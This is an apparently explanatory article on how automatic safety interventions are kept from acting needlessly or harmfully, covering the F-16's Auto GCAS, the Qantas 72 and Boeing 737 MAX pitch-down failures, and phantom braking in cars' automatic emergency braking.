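To keep the monitor from interfering, its designers needed to know when an alert pilot would consider a recovery too early. In a 1995 flight study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After every run, they rated the timing, their anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre was. The anxiety rating helped identify runs in which a pilot had started the recovery earlier or later than intended.

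Whitcomb and colleagues describe using the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a disoriented pilot trigger an automatic recovery, to develop the nuisance criteria. The system was useful for this research because the pilot chose only when to start the recovery and the autopilot flew it. A pilot who flew the pull-up by hand might start early to allow for a gentle pull, and it would be hard to separate the choice of when to start from the choice of how hard to pull.

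The study set the limit at 1.5 seconds of available reaction time. An intervention with less time remaining counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Burns describes the limit as about 1.5 seconds before impact, but Hobbs and colleagues count back from the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. In the 60-degree dive above, that moment comes about 2.8 seconds before impact, so the two definitions differ by that much.

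The interval between the limit and the last possible recovery is called the nuisance budget. Burns says the team designed the system to trigger with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remaining, well inside the budget. At 0.25 seconds, an aircraft in the 60-degree dive has 43 metres of height to spare. This margin has to cover errors in the aircraft's position, the elevation map and the autopilot's flying. A less accurate map would need a larger buffer, which would use up more of the budget.

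Pilots also cared how hard the aircraft pulled up. They accepted an intervention if it was both "timely and aggressive", and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) still treats this definition as the consensus. A gentle pull, like the half-strength braking in the earlier car example, would have to start before the pilot saw a need for it.

The pilots in the 1995 tests were alert and knew they were testing a recovery. Those conditions suit a rule about when not to interrupt an alert pilot, but the tests do not show how often unplanned interventions would occur in ordinary flying.

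### Flight tests and their counts

Published totals of automatic recoveries in flight differ because they cover different programmes and, in one case, different kinds of recovery. The oldest work used an experimental F-16, the AFTI/F-16. Skoog credits that programme, which covered both ground and air collision avoidance, with more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with over 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995, the system saved the test aircraft from a crash.

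The later Fighter Risk Reduction Project prepared Auto GCAS for service and finished its flights in 2010. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups "without a single failure". A short report in Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, which appears to be the same total rounded down. Fabara gives "more than 2,000 auto-recoveries" in a sentence about both Auto GCAS and the Pilot Activated Recovery System, so pilots probably started the extra few hundred themselves. The best figure for the monitor's own interventions in this final programme is 1,670, or about 16 per flight.

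Skoog's plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight. The team simulated every run first. The first flights over smooth terrain triggered the recovery with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. For selected reconstructions of accidents, the team then reduced the margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. If the control room called an abort before the recovery began, the pilot squeezed the gun trigger to start one and then recovered by hand.

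The 1.5-second minimum left more room than the 0.25 to 0.8 seconds at which the service version triggers. Under this plan, confidence in the smallest margins over smooth terrain had to come partly from simulation, which the flights were partly meant to check. The plan also included flights to check for nuisance interventions, first in structured runs and later in freer flying. Neither recovery total shows how often the system intervened unnecessarily, because most of the dives were set up to trigger it.

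### Why test pilots came to trust it

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots completed an online survey about their attitudes to Auto GCAS, their first impressions and their experience with it. Two to four researchers then interviewed them for about 20 to 60 minutes and asked why they trusted or distrusted the system. The researchers used a grounded-theory approach, looking for themes in the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance.

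These pilots valued the features that the designers had put in to keep the system from interfering. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to them. They also trusted the system because they knew how reliable it was and had seen it work in tests. The chevrons helped them anticipate an intervention, and the roll and 5-g pull matched what they would have done themselves.

The study is small and has no comparison group. It reports pilots' opinions of the system but not how often they switched it off in flight. Skoog, who managed the project, co-authored the study, so it was not independent. Test pilots also see far more recoveries than pilots in ordinary squadrons. *Automation saves another pilot*, published by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, quotes Skoog as saying that squadron pilots reversed their opinion within weeks of the system's introduction, after much initial resistance.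 Skoog is one of the system's strongest advocates, but his account is consistent with the interviews.

Lyons and colleagues also warn about too much trust. Pilots who expect a rescue may fly more aggressively, and the chevrons could make this easier by showing how close to the ground they can fly. The design depends on pilots flying as they did before they had the system. If they used its trigger as a routine cue to pull up, they would be relying on a manoeuvre that leaves only a fraction of a second for error.

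### Lives saved

The first save came in November 2014, when the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack. A second followed within two months over the Mediterranean, and by May 2016 there had been four. The Air Force Research Laboratory later reported that the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The highest published count, on the laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

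In 2012, Fabara reported a forecast that the system would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The system has already saved more than 10 people. These saves are weaker evidence than there is for stability control, because each depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when he is awake and pulls on the stick himself, as the first pilot did.

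The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Lyons and colleagues write, more precisely, that the designers intended it to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical accidents. The figure is therefore an estimate for past crashes, not a success rate in service. Calculating a success rate in service would require counting the dangerous dives in which the system failed as well as those in which it worked.

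The F-35 received the system seven years earlier than planned, according to FliegerWeb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*. It works much the same way there, comparing the aircraft's position with a terrain map, prompting the pilot to act, and taking over if the pilot does not respond.

Auto GCAS checks only for terrain, so its pull-up could carry the aircraft into another aircraft. Mid-air collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The laboratory developed a combined system that checks for both dangers and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. The system could not enter service because the aircraft had no suitable data link for exchanging their positions.

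### Crashes it did not prevent

Some aircraft did not have the system. Two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes in November and December 2014, while the Air Force was still installing it. A pilot whom the system saved around that time wrote that it might have prevented both crashes. Older F-16s are harder to equip because their analogue flight-control computers need new hardware to run the software. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS disappeared at night after its pilot reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* cites reports that the country's older jets may not get Auto GCAS until 2028.

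A crash near Las Vegas on 4 April 2018 illustrates how early a monitor must act. A pilot of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, lost consciousness in a descending half-loop at more than 8 g. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* states that the F-16 could no longer recover from the dive below 2,300 feet. It was falling at nearly 40,000 feet per minute, so it passed that height about 3.5 seconds before impact. The pilot regained enough awareness to pull back on the stick only about one second before impact. The board attributed the crash to his loss of consciousness, and its account of the flight does not mention Auto GCAS. The aircraft may not have had a working system, so the crash cannot be counted as a failed intervention.

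Other crashes happened in a phase of flight when the system must not act. Aerotech News reported that on 30 June 2020, an F-16 hit an antenna array just short of the runway at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina, and the pilot died. Auto GCAS has to stay passive during landing because an aircraft on a normal approach is always about to reach the ground. This prevents a dangerous pull-up on every approach, but it leaves a pilot who comes in too low without protection.

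Instrument failures can also disable Auto GCAS. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea partially lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS both failed within the next 30 seconds, and the aircraft crashed. That December, another F-16 crashed off South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit and the backup both failed in bad weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the pilot ejected safely. Auto GCAS could hardly have helped him, because it depends on the same navigation data.

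A monitor that shuts down in these conditions meets its first requirement, because a recovery based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. But a pilot in cloud without reliable instruments is also especially likely to become disoriented, so the monitor can be off when the pilot needs it most.

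## Two protective systems that pitched airliners down: Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Auto GCAS shuts down when its navigation data fails, because its first rule is to do no harm. Two protective systems on airliners kept acting on false data, and each pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean and threw passengers against the ceiling. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people in total, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX return service*. Neither system used machine learning, and on all three flights the software did what its designers had specified.

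### Angle of attack

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It differs from the angle at which the nose points, since an aircraft with its nose level can still have a high angle of attack if it is sinking fast. Airliners measure it with small vanes on the sides of the fuselage, which turn to line up with the airflow.

A system that guards against a high angle of attack pushes the nose down when the reading gets too high, because lowering the nose reduces the angle and keeps the wing from stalling. A correct reading then falls and the system stops, but a false one can stay high however far the nose drops, so the system may keep pushing.

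The A330's protection pitched the nose down by moving the elevators, the hinged flaps at the rear edge of the tail that pilots use to raise and lower the nose from moment to moment. The 737 MAX's system moved the stabiliser, the larger surface in front of the elevators. The stabiliser tilts slowly to set the trim, which is the balance that lets the aircraft hold its attitude without constant pressure on the controls. It stays where the last command left it, whereas the elevators return to normal when the command ends.

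### How false readings got through the A330's filter

Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and reconstructed the failure in *In-flight upset* (2011). The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet in smooth air when one of its three air data units started sending false values. These units process sensor readings into airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements for the rest of the aircraft. The faulty unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. It did not mark the false angle-of-attack values as invalid, so the flight control computers received brief, very high readings, or spikes, as if they were genuine.

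Airbus had designed the computers to cope with a faulty unit. They checked all three angles 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. Three rules dealt with a reading that looked wrong:

- If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the middle of the three values, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a unit's reading stayed too far from the middle value for more than 1 second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
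- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer took the current average of units 1 and 2. For that one sample, it neither compared the readings with unit 3 nor limited how far the value could jump.

The last rule let a spike through if it was present at a particular moment. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with the following sequence, timed from the start of the first spike, which triggered the hold.

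| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | Spikes, then returns to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, in a new spike | 2.3° | 26°, the average |
| About 1.6 s | Returns to normal | 2.3° | Starts to fall gradually from 26° |
| About 3.0 s | Normal | 2.3° | Falls below the level that triggers protection |

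Each spike lasted less than a second, so the computer never rejected the unit. The table also shows that the false value outlasted the spike that caused it. The computer normally limited how fast its value could change, so that a sudden false reading would have little effect. Once the false reading had got past this limit, it slowed the return to the correct value. The spike accounts for about 0.4 seconds of the first pitch-down command, and the slow return accounts for about 1.4 seconds.

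If the computer had used the middle of the three values, as it did for most other measurements, it would have ignored the spike. Airbus avoided this method for angle of attack because of where the sensors are. The sensor for unit 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while those for units 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. This happened in December 1991 during a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design, and the computers rejected unit 1's correct reading. The engineers fixed this by redesigning the calculation and adding the 1.2-second hold, but the change introduced a different problem with false readings.

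The filter still stopped nearly all the spikes on Qantas 72. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, producing false readings for half an hour without affecting the flight path. This record could easily have given engineers confidence in the filter, because its weakness appeared only when two spikes were separated by a particular interval.

### The size and length of the pitch-down

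Two functions in the flight control system responded to the false angle. High angle-of-attack protection lowers the nose to prevent a stall, and under the conditions of that flight it could move the elevators by up to about 4 degrees. Anti pitch-up compensation counteracts a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to raise its nose at high speed and high angles of attack, and it could move the elevators by up to 6 degrees. One false reading triggered both functions because they used the same value, and the system added their commands. The resulting 10-degree command was close to the most the two functions could produce.

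The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all before it began to climb. The cabin floor dropped faster than people could fall. The recorder near the middle of the aircraft measured a vertical acceleration of −0.8 g, and the ATSB estimates that it exceeded −1.2 g at the back.

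The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew, 12 of them seriously. Another 39 or so needed hospital treatment. Among the people whose activity the ATSB could establish, 31 per cent of those wearing seat belts were injured, compared with 93 per cent of those seated without them and 97 per cent of those out of their seats. The harm from the false intervention therefore depended heavily on whether people were wearing seat belts, which the flight control computers did not measure.

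A higher false reading would have done less damage. If the angle-of-attack value used by the computer had exceeded 30 degrees, the system would have switched to alternate law, a simpler mode without high angle-of-attack protection. With unit 2 at 2.3 degrees, that would have required a reading above 57.7 degrees from unit 1. The actual reading of 50.6 degrees was also implausible for an airliner in level cruise, but it was low enough to keep both functions active. The ATSB notes that checking whether each input was within a plausible range, or comparing it with the aircraft's pitch, could have prevented the flaw or reduced its effect.

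The designers had restricted both functions near the ground, where a false command would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, high angle-of-attack protection acted only if the reading stayed high for two seconds, by which time the system would already have rejected a unit giving false readings. Anti pitch-up compensation worked only with the landing gear and flaps retracted and above 65 per cent of the speed of sound, so it could not act on final approach. When Airbus simulated a false pitch-down just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely to have led to a crash.

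A less severe pitch-down followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. After that, fault detection made further large pitch-downs unlikely. Each flight control computer has two channels that perform the same calculation and compare results. Different teams wrote the software for each channel, but from the same specification, so both channels had the same flaw and accepted the same spikes. But they read the data at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. The computer registered this as a fault and passed control of the elevators to another computer. The computers never identified the bad angle of attack, but after the second pitch-down the system had recorded so many of these faults that it changed to alternate law, which took away part of the protection's authority.

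### How the flaw passed certification

In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered an incorrectly high angle of attack that would cause a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". It rated this outcome hazardous, the second most serious of four levels. Under the certification guidance, a hazardous failure should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. Airbus set a stricter target of once in a billion.

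The only way the assessment found for this to happen was for two of the three units to fail at once with similar false values. Airbus calculated that this was rare enough to meet its target. Airbus also considered single-unit failures, including spikes, and concluded that the filter could handle them all.

The engineers had worked mainly from known faults. The manufacturer's list of ways the air data unit could fail did not include repeated spikes that the unit marked as valid. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Testing could not cover every sequence of inputs, so the engineers chose tests that matched the stated requirements and the known faults. Only someone who already suspected the flaw would have had reason to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

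The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by starting instead with the calculation itself and checking what every kind of input would do in each of its modes, especially as it changed from one mode to another. The flaw lay in the change from holding an old value to using a new one. Checking every kind of input this way is impractical for a whole flight control system but feasible for one small, critical part of it.

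By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only case of this kind. The ATSB found that record consistent with the official requirement for a hazardous failure, though the rate is about 36 times Airbus's own target. A rate estimated from one event is also very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence range runs from about one event in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, so the flight record is not enough to confirm that the design met even the official requirement.

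Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that failed in this way. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure in December 2008, its crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds. New software then removed the 1.2-second hold. It still used the average of units 1 and 2, but it also checked each reading for repeated swings and rejected air data from any unit that produced them for the rest of the flight. Qantas's A330s had the first version of this software by November 2009.

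Investigators never found out what triggered the fault. They thought a software bug or radio interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck one of the unit's chips. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by the US airline JetBlue also pitched down in flight and lost 100 feet. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that the event injured 22 people and led to a mass grounding of Airbus jets for a software change. The same flaw is unlikely to have caused the 2025 event, because the A320's software had no 1.2-second hold and the ATSB had concluded that the Qantas fault would not have significantly affected that type.

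### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which makes the nose easier to pull up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a pilot is flying by hand and the angle of attack gets too high, MCAS tilts the stabiliser to push the nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX after the second crash. Its review of the redesigned aircraft (FAA, 2020) lists the faults that Boeing had to correct. The original MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. The aircraft had two, one on each side, but MCAS did not compare their readings, so it could not detect a false reading.

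On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (World of Aviation, 2019). The Indonesian investigators, the KNKT, found that a repairer had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor. The test in Boeing's maintenance procedure would have revealed the error, but the investigators could not establish that the mechanics had carried it out properly.

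The crew of the previous flight had struggled with similar problems. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), they left an incomplete entry in the defect log, and nobody fixed the fault before the aircraft flew again. Boeing had meant every MAX to show a warning when the two sensors disagreed, but according to the FAA, the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

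### How each correction allowed another command

The original MCAS had limited authority: at low speed, a single command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Press accounts put the limit at 0.6 degrees in Boeing's earlier design, which was meant for high-speed flight. Boeing raised the limit when it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the air pushes less strongly on the tail and the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. A false command at low speed could therefore move the stabiliser about four times as far as the earlier design allowed.

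The limit applied to each command, but MCAS could issue more than one. Pilots can move the stabiliser with an electric trim switch on the control column. In the original software, releasing this switch after a correction of any length reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. By this rule, MCAS would have issued only one command if the pilot had not used the switch.

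Each new command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. If s is the size of each command and c the average correction the pilot makes after it, the stabiliser's displacement after n rounds is

displacement = n × (s − c)

Suppose a pilot trims back 1.5 degrees after each nose-down command of 2.5 degrees. Each round leaves the stabiliser 1 degree further nose-down, so after three rounds it has moved 3 degrees. The next command takes it to 5.5 degrees, unless it reaches the end of its travel first. If each command were 0.6 degrees, the same pilot could cancel it with less than half as much trim. A pilot can hold the stabiliser in place only by fully reversing every command for as long as the false reading lasts, or by cutting off power to the trim motor.

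The elevators can compensate for a stabiliser that is slightly out of position, so a pilot may hold the nose up for a while by pulling back on the column. But the stabiliser is the larger surface, and the elevators have limited travel. The FAA found that several MCAS commands together could put the aircraft out of trim by an amount the crew "could not counter using only elevator control".

### The pilot response Boeing assumed

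Boeing's safety case relied on the pilots to deal with a false command. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". From those assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major, one level below hazardous. That rating made a single sensor acceptable under the certification rules. It also meant Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement.

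The assumption supports the rating because the commands do little harm if a pilot notices each one and reverses it at once. The rating meant that a second sensor was not required, although one would have made the pilot's response less critical. An error in the assumption about pilots therefore led Boeing both to underestimate the danger and to provide less protection against it. Airbus, by contrast, had rated a false pitch-down on the A330 as hazardous because its safety assessment assumed that the crew could not counteract one.

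The pilots also faced worse conditions than the assumption allowed for. A false angle of attack affects several cockpit instruments and warnings as well as MCAS, so the crew has to work out what has gone wrong while MCAS pushes the nose down. According to the FAA, flight data from both crashes showed that the crews could not manage the stabiliser and the other effects of the failed sensor at the same time. The Qantas crew had a similar problem, with a stream of fault messages and warnings of both stall and overspeed, which imply that the aircraft is flying too slowly and too fast. They could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data from unit 1, but no message or procedure pointed to that step. In both designs, the false data that triggered the protection also made it harder for the crew to find the cause.

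After the Lion Air crash, the FAA again relied on the pilots. On 7 November 2018, it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own, as a temporary measure while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA then required Boeing to ensure that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safety would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

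### Limits on each command and on the total

The redesigned MCAS uses both sensors but ignores them if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees (Jalopnik, *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*). MCAS then stays off for the rest of the flight, as does the wider speed-trim function it belongs to, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2020).

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It cannot act again until the reading has fallen back to a low value, and the pilot's trim switch no longer resets it. A sensor stuck on a high reading can therefore cause at most one command. Boeing states that pilots can always override the system's maximum command with the control column. According to the FAA, MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the elevators still have enough travel for the pilot to control the aircraft's pitch in the current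 conditions. This limit depends on the stabiliser's position and the pilot's remaining pitch control, so it restricts the total movement as well as the movement from a single command.

| | A330 in 2008 | 737 MAX before the redesign | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack readings | Three, of which the computer averaged two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Surface moved | Elevators | Stabiliser | Stabiliser |
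| Limit on size | About 10° of elevator | 2.5° per command at low speed | Enough elevator travel left for the pilot |
| Limit on repetition | Fault detection, after two pitch-downs | None while the reading stayed high and the pilot kept trimming | One command until the reading falls |
| After the command ends | Elevators return | Stabiliser stays in its new position | Stabiliser stays in its new position |

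The A330's command was abrupt, and the captain could not counter it for about two seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser more slowly, and the pilots could trim against it or switch off the trim motor, so a single MCAS command left them more control. But the A330 was at 37,000 feet and its elevators returned to normal within seconds, while MCAS could issue repeated commands shortly after takeoff, and their effects could add up. Limiting the size of each command protects the aircraft only if something also limits how many commands can follow and how much of their effect remains.

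The A330 case has a smaller version of the same problem. High angle-of-attack protection and anti pitch-up compensation each had its own limit, but their combined effect threw people against the ceiling. Airbus did not mention anti pitch-up compensation in its safety assessment's entry on false pitch-downs. The company told the ATSB that the entry covered it implicitly and that including it would not have changed the rating.

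Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that a small change to MCAS was enough to make a false activation harmless, even without the second sensor. This fits the arithmetic above. If MCAS had been limited to one command per event and had left the crew enough elevator travel to counter it, a bad reading would have left the aircraft out of trim but controllable. The second sensor further reduces the risk by making false commands rarer.

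Comparing two sensors also makes MCAS unavailable more often, because the computer cannot determine which one is right when they disagree and has to stop using both. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and the faults are independent. With one sensor, MCAS acts falsely on one flight in 100,000. With two that must agree, it acts falsely only when both fail on the same flight, which happens once in 10 billion flights. But a fault in either sensor now turns MCAS off, so it is unavailable on about two flights in 100,000. The comparison therefore makes false interventions much rarer but missed ones more common. According to Leeham News, this is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS or the speed-trim function.

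The figure of one in 10 billion also depends on the faults being independent. If one workshop miscalibrated both sensors in the same way, both would give the same false angle and the comparison would not catch the error. The A340 test flight showed that sensors can give wrong readings at the same time, even when none is faulty, because they are on the same side of the fuselage.

Comparing sensors also doesn't help if the error arises after the comparison. On Qantas 72, the sensor worked, but the unit that processed its readings produced the spikes. Leeham News reports that the redesigned MAX compares the angles after the flight control computers have processed them, so the check also catches processing errors. The FAA and Boeing found another possible failure inside the computers, which was extremely unlikely but dangerous unless the pilots reacted in time. Boeing added a monitor that compares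 the stabiliser commands of the two flight control computers and stops false ones.

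## Automatic emergency braking and false activation

The protections on the A330 and the 737 MAX acted on false measurements of the aircraft's own motion. Automatic emergency braking also depends on sensing the car's surroundings, because it must determine whether something ahead is an obstacle and whether the car will hit it. An error can make the car brake hard on an open road with traffic close behind. Drivers call this phantom braking, and the term in US regulations is false activation.

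### From detection to full braking

Most systems use a radar at the front of the car, a camera behind the windscreen, or both. According to AAA (2024), the US motoring organisation, an onboard computer processes the data continuously and applies the brakes once the risk passes set limits. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly but judges height and shape poorly, so a steel plate in the road or a bridge over it can resemble a stopped car. A camera recognises objects better but works less well in darkness, glare and rain. Requiring both to agree before braking reduces false braking but increases the number of missed obstacles, as with the two sensors on the redesigned MAX.

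The computer then estimates how soon the car would hit the object:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car travelling at 20 m/s will hit a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 2 seconds if it doesn't brake or steer away. Systems usually respond in stages as the time to collision gets shorter. An early Mercedes-Benz design warned the driver about 2.6 seconds before the predicted collision, braked at about 0.4 g with 1.6 seconds left, and braked fully with 0.6 seconds left. A false warning only annoys the driver, so the system can warn on weaker evidence than it needs for full braking.

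At low speeds, the system can still prevent a collision by braking after it is too late for the driver to steer away. Braking from speed v at deceleration a prevents contact with a stationary object if it starts when the time to collision is at least v/(2a). At 8 m/s², that is 0.5 seconds at 30 km/h, 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. The time a driver needs to steer round the object hardly depends on speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds, ignoring the time the swerve takes to build up.

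To avoid contact above roughly 47 km/h, a system must therefore brake while an alert driver could still steer clear. At 80 km/h, it has to brake about 0.6 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. Some of those drivers will be about to change lanes, which makes the braking a nuisance intervention. Early systems avoided the problem by working only at low speeds, or by braking so late that they made the crash less severe without preventing it. Volvo's City Safety, introduced in 2008, worked only below about 30 km/h.

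### What a false stop does to the car behind

Makers also limited the braking because of the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 metres apart, when the front one brakes for no reason. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay τ, then

gap lost = Δv × τ

where Δv is the speed that the false braking removes. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses 12 metres if the front car slows by 8 m/s. If the front car brakes to a standstill, the driver behind would need 45 metres and hits it.

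The deceleration does not appear in this formula. Limiting how hard the system brakes still helps, because the driver behind can then brake harder than the car in front. It also gives the driver in front more time to press the accelerator, which cancels the braking in many cars. But if the braking continues to a standstill, a close follower may hit the car. Limiting how much speed the system can remove in total protects the follower more reliably, for the same reason that MCAS needed a limit on its total movement as well as on each command.

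That limit also reduces the benefit. A system that can reduce speed by only 8 m/s prevents a collision with a stationary car at up to 29 km/h. At 80 km/h, it reduces the impact speed to about 51 km/h, which cuts the energy by about 59 per cent, but the crash is still serious. Concern about needless braking also shaped the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Grading the hazard under ISO 26262

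ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It requires engineers to list what could happen if a system malfunctions and to grade each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E1, for very rare driving situations, to E4, for those that make up more than 10 per cent of driving time. E3 covers 1 to 10 per cent.
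- **Controllability** runs from C1, where at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 per cent could. It includes other people on the road, such as the driver behind.

The three grades determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the development must be. The standard uses a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the strictest level. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The target for ASIL D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

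If a system falsely brakes a car fully to a standstill on a motorway with another car close behind, an engineer might grade the hazard S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C, or ASIL D if the car often drives in dense traffic. If the system can reduce speed only slightly, any impact is milder and more following drivers can avoid it. The grades might then be S2, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL A. These grades are illustrative, since each maker assesses its own design.

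A limit on authority can therefore make the software easier to certify. Developing an image-recognition program to ASIL D is very difficult. It is much easier to verify a small piece of code in the brake controller that stops the braking once the car has slowed by a set amount. Designers can apply the strict requirements to this limiter and weaker ones to the recognition software. The arrangement resembles Simplex, except that the limiter restrains an unverified component that is itself a safety monitor.

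Missed interventions usually get a much lower grade than false braking, because analysts assume the driver is still responsible for braking. Manufacturers therefore have a stronger reason to prevent false braking than to catch every obstacle.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A radar that mistakes a bridge for a stopped lorry may have no broken part, and its software may follow its specification. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, which arise because the intended design is not good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it search for such situations and test them, but they cannot list every one in advance.

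### Crashes prevented, and cars struck from behind

The evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes is strong. AAA cites NHTSA studies showing that it reduces rear-end crashes by up to 49 per cent. In January 2025, a partnership in which NHTSA and carmakers pool data reported reductions of 46 per cent for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those of 2021 to 2023. For frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 9 per cent.

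In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars that had both collision warning and automatic braking with cars that had neither. Cars with both systems ran into the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often, but other vehicles struck them from behind 20 per cent more often. If the two kinds of crash were equally common among cars without the systems, cars with both were involved in 15 per cent fewer rear-end crashes overall.

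The increase is the harm the calculation for the following driver predicts. It does not show that the braking was false, because a car that correctly stops for an obstacle can also surprise the driver behind, and the crash records do not separate the two cases. The study also covers early systems, and the increase should shrink as more of the following cars get automatic braking.

Newer systems work at higher speeds. In the AAA track tests, 2024 models avoided every collision at speeds up to 35 mph (56 km/h), while cars from 2017 and 2018 avoided about half. At 55 mph (89 km/h), none of the 2024 models avoided the collision.

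### Recalls and investigations for braking without cause

Some false braking comes from software errors that carmakers can find and correct. In 2019, Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in the United States because faulty programming could make them brake for nonexistent obstacles. In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update to its experimental driver-assistance software. A communication fault between two chips made the software misjudge the speed of other objects, which could trigger false warnings and braking. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries and corrected the fault with another update.

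Other cases have taken much longer. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. The agency had 278 complaints of braking without cause, including six that reported collisions with minor injuries. Honda suggested that some drivers did not understand the system's limits. In April 2024, NHTSA moved to a more detailed analysis covering about 3 million vehicles.

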